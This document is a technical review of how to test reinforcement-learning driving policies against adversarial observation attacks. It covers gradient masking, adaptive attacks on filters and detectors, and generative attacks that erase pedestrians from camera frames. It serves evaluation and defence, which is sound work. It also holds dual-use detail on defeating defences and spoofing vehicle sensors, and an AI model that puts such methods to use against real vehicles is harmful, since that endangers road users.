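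A designer can reduce false stops by requiring several alarms in a row. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and independent errors, five consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 90 hours. In practice they would be more frequent, because an unusual scene such as roadworks remains unusual for many steps. Waiting for five alarms takes about half a second, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres. The sparse attacks in *Less is More* needed to attack only two to three and a half steps on average to cause a crash, so many of them would never trigger a stop.

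## Testing a defended policy

A low collision rate under attack can mean that the policy is robust or only that the attack was weak. A better attack might succeed where the tested one failed, so the policy's success rate under the tested attack is an upper limit on its success rate in the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore advise anyone who builds a defence to try as hard as possible to defeat it. They wrote mainly about image classifiers, but most of their advice also applies to driving policies. Reinforcement learning has no standard procedure for these tests. Mohan and colleagues built their RoAd-RL library because researchers test with custom code and inconsistent protocols, which makes results hard to reproduce.

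### Eight tests in order

Before testing, testers should freeze everything that will run in the car: the policy's weights, any filter or detector, and the scaling of the observation. They should also write down the threat model and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, though random numbers may stay secret if the defence draws them afresh at every step.

1. Drive the defended policy without an attack. Count the episodes that end in success, in a collision and in neither. If the defence includes a detector, count its false alarms too.
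2. Run the planned attack on a policy of the same type that has no defence. If this policy keeps driving safely, the attack is too weak to test the defended one.
3. Add random noise within the budget. Every deliberate attack should do more damage than this.
4. Run gradient attacks with one step, then with 10, 50, 100 and more, each from several random starting points. Keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing.
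5. Train a new attacker against the frozen policy.
6. Design an adaptive attack that targets the policy and its defence as one system.
7. Repeat the strongest attacks over a range of ε, from zero to a size at which the policy should fail.
8. Repeat them in traffic that the policy has never encountered, with different densities, drivers and arrival times. Train the learned attacker again for this traffic.

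The cheap tests come first because a policy that crashes under ten gradient steps needs no further testing.

Tests with random noise are easy to get wrong. Fan and colleagues drew their noise from a sphere of radius 0.05 around the true observation. The observation has 26 entries, so the noise typically changed each one by about 0.01, a fifth of the change their attacker could make to each entry at ε = 0.05. They report how far the noise shifted the policies' actions, but not how many cars crashed.

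In step 4, a second gradient attack adds little if it works in almost the same way as the first, as with BIM and PGD. A gradient-free attack is more useful, as is computing perturbations on the undefended policy and testing them on the defended one. For a left-turn policy, a gradient-free attack is easy to run because the observation is short and the attack doesn't have to work in real time.

More gradient steps should bring the attack closer to its own objective, such as a target acceleration. They do not necessarily cause more collisions, because a larger shift in the action can be harmless. It is therefore best to check that the attack converges on single observations before counting crashes.

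### A new attacker for the finished policy

Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a policy with the attack it was trained against probably overestimates its robustness, even if that attack was the strongest one known. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an example from multi-agent systems, in which retrained policies failed again against new attackers trained with a different number of hostile agents.

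When Sun and colleagues introduced PA-AD, they measured how much the choice of attacker matters. They attacked three trained policies for the simulated robot Ant, using the same budget of 0.15 for every attack. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Attack | PPO with state-adversarial penalty | ATLA with memory and penalty | The same, but trained against PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,292 | 5,359 | 5,469 |
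| Random noise | 4,986 | 5,366 | 5,496 |
| Maximal action difference | 4,662 | 5,240 | 5,328 |
| Robust Sarsa | 3,412 | 4,136 | 4,124 |
| SA-RL | 2,511 | 3,765 | 3,694 |
| PA-AD | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |
| Average over the five attacks | 2,855 | 3,745 | 4,326 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would have concluded that the ATLA policy kept 70 per cent of its reward, but under PA-AD it kept only 4 per cent. The policy in the last column did much better, but it had been trained against PA-AD, so nobody has yet tested it against a stronger attack of a kind it wasn't trained against.

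The strength of a learned attacker also depends heavily on its settings. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers with different settings against each reported policy: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with robust Sarsa. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Andam and colleagues tested each attacker over 1,000 episodes and compared policies by their lowest score across the three types of attack.

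No type of attacker was always the strongest. One HalfCheetah policy scored 3,728 under SA-RL, compared with 4,510 under PA-AD and 4,681 under robust Sarsa. But PA-AD did the most damage to one of the Walker policies, which scored 1,603 under it and 3,108 under SA-RL. A tester who used only one type of attacker would have overestimated the robustness of at least one of these policies.

The search also produced much lower scores for RADIAL. Oikarinen and colleagues' RADIAL policy for Walker had scored 4,475 under the maximal action difference attack. Andam and colleagues trained their own RADIAL policy, and the strongest attacker reduced its score to 543 with a smaller budget. Their policy also scored lower without an attack, at 3,114, so the two results are not directly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from the attackers.

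Attacking one policy this thoroughly took about 1,382 CPU-hours, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. At that rate, 50 attackers would take about 30 CPU-hours, which most research groups can manage. Attacking a driving policy could take considerably more or less time, because traffic simulators run at different speeds.

Andam and colleagues trained policies with each method using many settings, attacked the more promising ones and reported the one that did best under attack. Someone who trains a single policy with the same method should expect a lower score than the study reports.

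### Gradient masking

Some defences make a gradient attack fail without making the policy any safer. This is called *gradient masking*. The harmful perturbations still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them.

A filter that rounds its input shows how this happens. In the braking example, the car brakes if $M = 0.7-4d-3v$ is positive, and the true observation is $d=0.30$ and $v=-0.20$. The filter rounds both entries to the nearest multiple of 0.02. A tiny change to $d$ or $v$ doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the observation unchanged. A test with FGSM at ε = 0.02 therefore finds no failure. But an attacker with the same budget can report $d=0.32$ and $v=-0.18$, which the filter passes on unchanged. $M$ is then −0.04 and the car keeps its speed. Even random noise within the budget finds this failure in about one draw in 16.

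Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine learning conference, all proposed as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three ways a defence can obscure the gradients an attacker uses. Gradients may be missing or wrong, as with rounding. They may be random because the defence adds noise, so a gradient computed for one draw is a poor guide to the next. Or they may shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit, which can happen when a defence passes the observation through a network many times, as a diffusion filter does.

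A driving policy can also mask gradients by accident. SAC usually squeezes the policy's output into the range from −1 to 1 with a function that is almost flat near both ends, so the gradient almost vanishes when the policy brakes nearly as hard as it can. The tester can avoid this by computing the gradient of the output before it is squeezed.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One gradient step does more damage than many.
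- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- A very large ε does not break the policy.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε does not make the attack more successful.

An unlimited attack should make a classifier get every picture wrong, but it may not make a driving policy crash in every episode, since the road may be empty. With a very large ε, false observations can produce any action that the policy ever takes, so a better reference than 100% is the crash rate when an attacker overwrites the acceleration command. In *Less is More*, this caused a crash in nearly every left turn. If an attack with a very large ε causes far fewer crashes than that, it is probably failing to find perturbations that would cause more, unless the policy has an unusually narrow range of actions.

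A defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied image classifiers with random noise in their internal weights, a defence that passes all five checks. Under a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, a noisy network classified 60.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 50.9 per cent for the same network without noise. When the attacker averaged gradients over the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, slightly worse than that of the network without noise.

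### Attacking the defence as well as the policy

To attack a random defence, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many draws of its randomness. If $g(o,z)$ is the filter's output for the random numbers $z$, and $J$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, the attacker follows

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\nabla_o\, J\big(\pi(g(o,z_k))\big).$$

With enough draws of $z$, the noise in the gradient cancels and the attacker finds a perturbation that works for most values of $z$. Popovic and colleagues used 25 draws in the experiment above. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness at one value first. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is causing the failure, and the tester should correct it before turning the randomness back on.

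A filter without usable gradients needs a substitute. Most filters are meant to return something close to the true observation, so $g(o)\approx o$. The attacker runs the real filter forwards and, when computing the gradient, pretends that it did nothing:

$$\nabla_o\, \pi(g(o)) \approx \nabla_x\, \pi(x)\big|_{x=g(o)}.$$

In the rounding example, this gives the original slopes of −4 and −3. The attacker moves both entries by 0.02, and the car no longer brakes. If a filter changes the observation a lot, the attacker can train a smooth network to imitate it and use that network's gradient. The network should replace the filter only in the gradient calculation. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in the forward pass as well made their attack far less effective or useless.

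These methods apply to most of the filters proposed for driving, including the highway ensemble, whose developers attacked only the undefended policy. If the defence has memory, the attacker also has to account for how a perturbation at one step changes the filter's output several steps later.

If the defense includes a detector, the attacker has to mislead the policy without causing an alarm, so the attack's objective also needs a penalty for observations that the detector would reject. The defender should report crashes and false alarms for several alarm thresholds, because a detector that rejects almost everything will stop almost every attack.

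Testers should always compare an adaptive attack with the ordinary one. If the adaptive attack does less damage, as Xiong and colleagues' attack on their detect-and-denoise defence often did, it needs improving. Testers can also check a new attack by trying it on a policy known to be weak, because if it fails there too, the problem is in the attack.

### What to count

For driving, the main result is the collision rate, because average reward can hide crashes. The share of episodes that end in neither success nor a collision should be reported with it, because otherwise a car that never enters a junction looks safe.

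Averaging reward over several attacks is also misleading. In the Ant table, the policy with the state-adversarial penalty averaged 2,855 points over five attacks, but the strongest attack reduced its reward to −1,296. Attackers do not pick their method at random, and including weak attacks raises the average without making the policy more robust.

Carlini and colleagues go further and take the worst case separately for each test example. In a driving test, this means replaying each traffic situation under every attack and recording whether any of them causes a crash. With $c_{i,a}=1$ if attack $a$ causes a collision in situation $i$, and 0 otherwise, the rate over $n$ situations is

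$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a c_{i,a}.$$

Suppose two attacks each cause crashes in 20 of the same 200 situations, a collision rate of 10 per cent. If no situation appears in both sets of crashes, at least one attack succeeds in 20 per cent of situations. A real attacker could reach this combined rate only by knowing in advance which attack suits the traffic. The combined rate is still useful because it warns that neither attack has found all of the policy's weaknesses. The simulator must replay each situation exactly, because otherwise repeated attempts would raise the rate by chance.

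Training also adds variation, since two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights can produce policies that behave very differently under attack. A car uses only one policy, so researchers should train several, test each one separately and publish the worst result alongside the mean. A manufacturer that has already chosen a policy needs results for that policy.

### How many episodes are enough

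No crash in 200 episodes does not mean a collision rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 200 episodes, $p$ is 1.49 per cent. At that rate, a car that made ten such turns a day would crash about once a week. For larger tests, $p$ is approximately $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 episodes without a crash, and one in a million requires about three million.

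Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one directly. This is a reason to test with attacks even if nobody is expected to attack the car.

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation among episodes of the same kind, not for stronger attackers or different traffic. If a policy completes 3,000 episodes against one attacker without a collision, its collision rate against that attacker is probably below 0.1 per cent, but its rate against a different attacker is still unknown.

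When comparing two policies, the tester should run both in the same traffic situations and look at the situations where only one crashed. This removes much of the variation caused by some situations being harder than others. Repeating the same 200 situations five times does not give 1,000 independent results.

### Auditing the IGCARL left-turn results

Fan and colleagues' published table of results for IGCARL shows how these checks work. Each evaluation has 200 episodes, and the attacker may perturb every step. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the published spread, followed by collision rates.

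| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 ± 0 / 0 | 41.3 ± 31.5 / 58.7 | 3.5 ± 0.8 / 96.5 | 1.0 ± 0.5 / 99.0 |
| SAC | 100 ± 0 / 0 | 99.2 ± 0.5 / 0.6 | 35.4 ± 19.8 / 64.6 | 6.5 ± 7.0 / 93.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 ± 15.1 / 22.3 | 57.0 ± 22.1 / 34.4 | 3.4 ± 1.7 / 45.3 | 5.3 ± 0.6 / 76.5 |
| SAC-Lag | 100 ± 0 / 0 | 98.5 ± 0.8 / 1.4 | 16.8 ± 1.3 / 83.3 | 4.8 ± 3.7 / 92.3 |
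| FNI-RL | 100 ± 0 / 0 | 90.4 ± 2.5 / 9.6 | 50.3 ± 0.7 / 49.8 | 7.0 ± 0.5 / 93.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 ± 3.4 / 1.5 | 97.4 ± 2.5 / 2.5 | 57.3 ± 23.3 / 42.8 | 68.2 ± 2.3 / 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 100 ± 0 / 0 | 96.0 ± 4.0 / 4.0 | 74.5 ± 1.3 / 25.5 | 87.2 ± 1.8 / 12.8 |

Under attack, the undefended PPO policy's success rate falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, and SAC's falls to 6.5 per cent. Safety training without an adversary offers little protection at the larger attack budgets. SAC-Lag, which has an explicit safety constraint, does worse than plain SAC at ε = 0.03.

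The results at ε = 0.01 are a weak test of any defence, since plain SAC still completes 99.2 per cent of its turns. IGCARL is slightly behind SAC, SAC-Lag and DARRL at this ε, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement of "at least 27.9%" over state-of-the-art methods.

That 27.9 per cent is a relative gain at ε = 0.05. IGCARL's success rate of 87.17 per cent is 1.279 times DARRL's 68.17, a difference of 19 percentage points. IGCARL also has 60 per cent fewer crashes, which is a larger relative improvement. The gap in success rate is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error would be about 8 points even with only 200 independent episodes per policy.

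The results at the two larger budgets are harder to explain. IGCARL crashes in 25.5 per cent of turns at ε = 0.03 but in 12.8 per cent at ε = 0.05, and DARRL's collision rate falls from 42.8 to 31.8 per cent. Under a true worst-case attack, a fixed policy's collision rate cannot fall as the budget grows.

Fan and colleagues may have trained a separate policy for each budget, and a policy trained against larger perturbations could well be more robust. The table fits this explanation, since the five policies trained without an adversary all crash more often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, while the two trained with one crash less often. But Fan and colleagues don't report whether they trained separate policies. If they did, a defender would need to know how each one performs at all three budgets, because the car can use only one.

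If the same policy was tested at both values of ε instead, the attacker at ε = 0.05 must have missed perturbations that the attacker at 0.03 found. The true success rate at ε = 0.05 would then be at most about 74.5 per cent for IGCARL and about 57 per cent for DARRL. Chance could also explain DARRL's improvement, because its results vary widely at ε = 0.03, but IGCARL's results vary too little for that.

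The number of runs is also unclear. An average over $n$ runs of 200 episodes must be a multiple of $0.5/n$ percentage points. The reported decimals fit five runs with no attack and five at ε = 0.01, but four at ε = 0.03 and three at ε = 0.05. This is only an inference, but if some runs are missing, readers need to know why.

The paper also doesn't define the ± values. If they are standard deviations between runs, DARRL's 98.5 ± 3.35 without an attack is consistent with five runs of 200 episodes, four with no crashes and one with 15. A difference that large suggests the runs used separately trained policies. FNI-RL's results at ε = 0.03, however, vary by only 0.65 points, although chance alone should produce about 3.5 points in independent tests of that size. Those runs may have repeated the same traffic with the same policy.

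The text and the table give different success rates for TD3 without an attack. They also differ on speed, with IGCARL 2.5 per cent slower than SAC-Lag according to the text but 4.2 per cent slower according to the table's average speeds without an attack (12.57 m/s for IGCARL and 13.12 m/s for SAC-Lag).

Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL and DARRL in traffic that differed from the training traffic. At ε = 0.05, IGCARL's success rate was about 10 per cent higher than DARRL's, a smaller advantage than in the training traffic. The paper gives vehicle arrival probabilities of 0.03 and 0.07 per second for these tests and 0.5 for training. If these figures are correct, both tests used much lighter traffic than training did. However, 0.03 and 0.07 may be misprints for 0.3 and 0.7, the values that Wei and colleagues used.

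The biggest gap in the evidence is the choice of attacker. The test attack has the same design as the adversary used to train IGCARL, and the paper doesn't specify whether a new attacker was trained for each finished policy. DARRL wasn't trained against this kind of attack, so some of the 19 points may come from IGCARL's training on similar attacks. Testing against new attackers with other objectives and search methods would show how much.

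### What a credible report contains

- The threat model, with ε converted into metres and metres per second, the number of steps the attacker may perturb, and what the attacker knows.
- Success, collision and non-completion rates without an attack, and under the same attack for an undefended policy.
- Results for random noise and for gradient attacks with enough steps to converge.
- The strongest result from several attackers trained afresh against the finished policy.
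- An adaptive attack on the complete system, including every filter and detector.
- Collision rates over a range of ε, with a clear statement of which policy was tested at each value.
- Separate results for each training seed, with the number of episodes and confidence intervals.
- Results in traffic not used for training or for choosing the policy.
- The code and the weights of the policies that produced the results.

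## Why robustness to one attack may not carry over to another

IGCARL's test attacker may have been too similar to its training adversary, and the same doubt applies to most results in this field. Once trained, a policy may face an attacker that makes larger changes, plans further ahead or times its attacks differently. The attacker may also alter observations in ways that can't be described by limits on the change to each entry, or design the attack after studying the defence. Defended policies have failed against several of these kinds of attack, though they often retain some protection.

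### What training covers

Let $D$ be the set of true observations that the policy encounters in training, and $B(s)$ the set of false ones that the adversary may show in place of $s$. At best, training covers

$$U=\bigcup_{s\in D}B(s),$$

which is every false observation within the budget of some true one. The training loss depends only on what the policy does in $U$. Two networks that agree everywhere in $U$ do equally well in training, even if one brakes and the other accelerates at some observation outside it. In practice an adversary covers less than $U$, because it tries only a few of the perturbations allowed around each observation.

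An attack can fall outside $U$ by using a larger budget or a different kind of change, so that the false observation lies outside every $B(s)$. It can also stay within the budget and steer the car into situations missing from $D$, where the policy has not been trained on false readings.

The space outside $U$ is large. For an observation of 26 numbers, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the box around each observation by $1.4^{26}$, or about 6,300. That figure overstates the danger, since most of the added observations would not cause a crash. Networks also tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so behaviour learned in $U$ often extends some way past its edge, though only testing can show how far.

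False observations inside $U$ cause a different problem. Suppose an attacker shows the policy a convincing picture of an empty crosswalk when a pedestrian is on it. The policy was trained on many pictures of empty crosswalks and correctly learned to drive on, and more training of the same kind strengthens this response.

### Larger budgets

How well a policy withstands perturbations beyond the budget it was trained on depends on the training method. In Pong, RADIAL still played perfectly when the pixel perturbation budget grew fivefold, while SA-DQN's perfect play collapsed. In the left-turn scenario, criticality-aware training lost much of its protection as ε rose from 0.05 to 0.07.

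Some defences also use the budget ε at run time. BP-DQN, Sun and Zheng's history-based method, needs ε or an estimate of it to set the width of its range of possible true states.

Suppose the designer assumes errors of up to 10 metres, but the attacker can shift a distance reading by 15. An oncoming car closes at 15 m/s, and its true distances, one second apart, are 50, 35 and 20 metres. The attacker changes the readings to 65, 50 and 35. From the first reading, the method calculates that the distance is between 55 and 75 metres. One second later it predicts 40 to 60 metres, which is exactly the range that the new reading of 50 allows. The third range is 25 to 45 metres. The readings are consistent with each other, so they trigger no alarm, but the true distance is outside the range every time. Even a car that acts on the shortest distance in the range overestimates the true distance by 5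 metres.

Assuming a very large ε can make the policy too cautious. The reading can be ε away from the truth, and the worst state the policy considers can be another ε away from the reading. With an assumed error of 10 metres, a car may therefore treat an oncoming vehicle as 20 metres closer than it is and pass up gaps it could safely have used.

### Longer plans and different timing

DARRL provides the most direct driving evidence on planned attacks. Fan and colleagues describe its training adversary as optimising one step at a time, and they test DARRL against an attacker that plans a sequence. In one test episode they plotted, at ε = 0.05, the attack hardly changed DARRL's accelerations over the first ten steps, before the car reached the junction, but the car crashed while crossing. FNI-RL, trained without an adversary, was just as steady on the approach, so DARRL's adversarial training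 may have contributed little to this early steadiness.

Over all episodes, though, much of DARRL's protection carried over to the planning attacker. At ε = 0.05, DARRL completed about two-thirds of its turns, while plain SAC completed fewer than one in ten.

Robustness carries over less predictably between attacks that differ in timing. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained against an adversary that could attack at every step did worse under sparse attack than the policy trained on five attacked steps, even though the first adversary could also have chosen to attack at only five. The policy trained on five attacked steps apparently often failed to finish the turn under continuous attack. An adversary that could produce a certain attack will not necessarily produce it often enough for the policy to learn from it.

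Different traffic also changes $D$, but the adversarially trained policies held up fairly well under this change. Fan and colleagues tested two extra traffic settings. IGCARL and DARRL remained relatively stable in both, while FNI-RL's success rate in the denser setting dropped from about 80 per cent to below 10 as the budget grew.

### Noise, brightness and rotation

Training against the worst perturbations within a budget may not always protect against random ones, even though random ones do less damage. Fan and colleagues found that random noise sometimes shifted DARRL's action by more than 0.2, which would be about 1.5 m/s² if actions run from −1 to 1, while IGCARL's shifts stayed below 0.15. They conclude that DARRL's robustness does not generalise well to random noise. The evidence is weak, because only a few of DARRL's shifts were that large and an isolated error of this size may be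 harmless.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Ezgi Korkmaz tested Atari policies against a wider range of ordinary image changes: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a slight change of perspective, small rotations, and shifts of a pixel or two. None requires knowledge of the policy. Rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary BankHeist policy's score by 99.7 per cent.

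Korkmaz then applied the same changes to policies trained with RADIAL and the double-DQN version of SA-DQN. At these strengths, robust training mostly made no difference. In BankHeist and Pong, both protected policies and the ordinary one lost at least 80 per cent of their scores in every case but one. The exception was blur in BankHeist, which lowered SA-DQN's score by 0.3 per cent and the ordinary policy's by 98.3 per cent.

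Korkmaz's stronger claim, that ordinary policies are more robust, rests on a second experiment that varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made an adversarially trained policy collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as the other settings suggest, these changes are 3 to 20 times the one-level limit that SA-DQN and RADIAL usually train with. The test therefore combines a new kind of change with a larger one. This could explain why the adversarially trained policy failed, but not why the ordinary one did better.

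Korkmaz offers an explanation for this based on *spatial frequency*, which describes how quickly brightness varies across an image. Pixel noise and sharp edges have high frequencies, while the gradual change from a bright sky to a dark road has a low one. In the game Riverraid, computed perturbations added high-frequency content, while changes in brightness, contrast and perspective mainly weakened the low frequencies. On this account, a policy trained to resist only high-frequency changes may become more vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

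SA-DQN's resistance to blur fits this explanation, because blur mainly affects high frequencies. RADIAL's result does not fit, because RADIAL trains against the same kind of bounded pixel change as SA-DQN but lost 98.5 per cent of its BankHeist score to the same blur. The explanation also has no obvious equivalent when the policy's input is a list of 26 distances and speeds. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the concern that certified training limits how well policies generalise, and criticises earlier studies for lacking a way to explain where the remaining weaknesses lie.

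A later test was more favourable to some defences. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four of Korkmaz's changes on an undefended DQN policy, SA-DQN, and DMBP, the diffusion filter that uses past observations. The table gives scores in Pong, which range from −21 (worst) to 21 (perfect).

| Change to the image | DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
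|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

SA-DQN coped with the brightness change much better than the ordinary policy, whereas Korkmaz found the opposite. The two tests probably used brightness changes of different strengths. DMBP handled all four changes although its diffusion model had been trained only on clean images. For larger rotations and shifts, Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on randomly rotated or shifted images. It then scored about 20 on the rotations and 19 on the shifts. This is a practical way to enlarge $U$, but the defender has to think of the change in advance.

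### False scenes that look real

None of these changes alters the driving situation the image shows. A rotated image of a street with a pedestrian still contains the pedestrian, and a filter that straightens the image restores the original view. Sun and colleagues designed an attack, SHIFT, that changes the content of the scene instead. It creates false frames with an image generator trained on normal driving, so they look like ordinary ones.

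In an example from AirSim, one version of the attack, SHIFT-O, shows the street as it is but without the pedestrians and bicycles at the crosswalk. The other version, SHIFT-I, shows a consistent imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. In both cases the policy drives on towards people who are still there. In Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a busy road, SHIFT-O can also add a nonexistent car, which makes the player hesitate.

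A per-pixel budget cannot describe a change like this. Suppose a pedestrian occupies 10 × 4 pixels of an 84 × 84 image, and removing them changes each of those pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about five times a budget of 15/255, so the false image lies far outside $B(s)$. But only 40 of the 7,056 pixels change, so the total change is about 35 times smaller than if an attacker had altered every pixel by 15/255. Robust training with a budget of 15/255 would therefore cover speckled images of the crosswalk but not the clean image without a pedestrian.

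Sun and colleagues compare attacks by whether the false observation changes the meaning of the scene, fits the observations that came before it, and stays close to the real scene. They argue that no current attack fully achieves all three.

| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits earlier observations | Stays close to the real scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel-bounded changes | No | Yes | Yes |
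| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly, because objects vanish suddenly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparison in Freeway is the clearest evidence of robustness failing to carry over from one attack to another, because only the attack on the defence, DP-DQN, changes. DP-DQN combines a diffusion filter with a cautious choice of action. An undefended DQN policy scores 34.1 without an attack.

| Attack on DP-DQN in Freeway | Score | Actions changed |
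|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Making the pixel-bounded attack 15 times larger lowered DP-DQN's score by only about one more point. The filter removes speckle but does not remove a convincing false scene. The last column also shows that the number of changed actions is a poor guide to the damage. Rotation changed more of DP-DQN's actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered its score far less, presumably because SHIFT-O caused errors at moments when they mattered.

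In AirSim, the undefended policy scored 40.3 without an attack. The next table gives the scores when the attacker could interfere at every step.

| Policy | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 20.8 | 6.2 |

The two diffusion defences roughly doubled the score under SHIFT-O, which leaves most of the scene accurate, but no defended policy did better than the undefended one under SHIFT-I, where the whole journey is imaginary. SA-DQN, WocaR and CAR-DQN, which train for stable outputs, did worse than the undefended policy under both versions.

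These scores are episode rewards averaged over ten runs, so they do not show how many cars hit something and how many merely stopped. The results table includes an unattacked score only for the undefended policy, so CAR-DQN's 0.6 may partly reflect poor driving in AirSim even without an attack. Because the comparison with pixel-bounded attacks used Freeway, the AirSim scores alone do not prove that a defence worked against one attack and failed against another.

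A smaller test in highway-env fills part of this gap, using a PPO policy with continuous actions, with and without the DMBP filter in front of it. Without an attack, the policy scored 23.3 on its own and 22.5 with the filter. The maximal action difference attack reduced the unfiltered score to 2.7, and DMBP raised it to 16.8. The policy scored 2.0 without the filter and 4.4 with it under SHIFT-O, and 0.8 and 2.5 under SHIFT-I. The filter thus recovered about two-thirds of the loss under the older attack and about a tenth or less under the newer SHIFT attacks.

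Sun and colleagues also limited the attacker to the quarter of steps where the policy's values for its best and worst actions differed most. This made SHIFT-O much weaker in some settings. In the shooting game Doom, four of the five defended policies scored 61 to 65, close to the unattacked policy's 75.4, but in AirSim, DMBP's score hardly changed, at 22.8.

SHIFT-I remained strong in AirSim, with scores between 3.9 and 10.5. But for this version, the limit of a quarter of the steps counts only the frames chosen to cause harm. In the steps between, SHIFT-I still feeds the policy imaginary frames to keep the false journey consistent. These results therefore don't show that occasional access to the camera is enough for the attack.

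### How realistic the SHIFT attacker is

Sun and colleagues describe their threat model as a worst case. The attacker knows the policy and every defence, has a clean copy of the environment, and sees the true state at every moment. The attacker must also be able to replace the entire camera image before it reaches the policy. Someone with that much control over a car's software might have simpler ways to make it crash. The attack is more plausible if the camera link is exposed but the rest of the software is well protected.

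Generating a false frame took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card, ten times as long as a gradient attack. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use. A car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres in that time, and an ordinary camera records several frames, so the attack as tested would suit a policy that selects an action a few times a second.

The false frames were hard to detect. In Freeway, two standard change detectors that compared successive frames missed both versions of SHIFT but caught all the pixel-bounded attacks at 15/255. A classifier trained to recognise AI-generated images flagged more than 95 per cent of the generator's ordinary output, but only 3 to 5 per cent of SHIFT frames in Pong and Freeway. However, the classifier had not trained on SHIFT frames, and a defender who knew about the attack could include them in its training data. One measure of realism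 also favours SHIFT, because it uses the same detector network that guided the attack towards realistic images.

SHIFT-I fails as soon as the policy receives a single true observation before the crash, because that observation doesn't match the imaginary journey. A vehicle could get one from a radar or a second camera on a separate connection, unless the attacker controls that too. The extra sensor might help less against SHIFT-O, whose scene is correct except for the missing pedestrian, but it would still contradict the image if it detected the pedestrian.

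None of this work covers policies that receive a short list of numbers. For those policies, the equivalent of removing a pedestrian would be removing an oncoming car from the list. If software divides distances by 200 metres and reports an empty direction as 200 metres, hiding a car 40 metres away changes its distance entry by 0.8, which is 16 times the budget of 0.05 in the left-turn tests. The low collision rates of IGCARL and criticality-aware training therefore do not show whether either method protects against an attacker who can make a vehicle disappear.

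### Opponents that study the defence

An attacker who acts after a defence has been built can look for the weaknesses it leaves. When Sun and Zheng presented their history-based method in 2024, they said that a strong attacker that could exploit or manipulate the agent's belief about the true state remained an open problem. A year later, SHIFT, an attack they helped to develop, broke their own DP-DQN. The imaginary version of SHIFT does something close to what they had described. Much of the earlier robustness had come from the limits of the attacks used to test it.

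A new attacker can defeat a defended policy without having a larger budget or changing a different part of the observation. PA-AD defeated the ATLA policy for the robot Ant with the same budget as SA-RL, and newly trained lead cars defeated the ARC policy trained against only one adversary.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) found that newly trained adversaries could still beat Go programs that had trained against known adversaries. Go should be a good setting for a defence because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the program can play as many practice games as its developers' computing budget allows. Training against known attacks should therefore be expected to leave weaknesses in a driving policy too, since it has noisy sensors and much less training.

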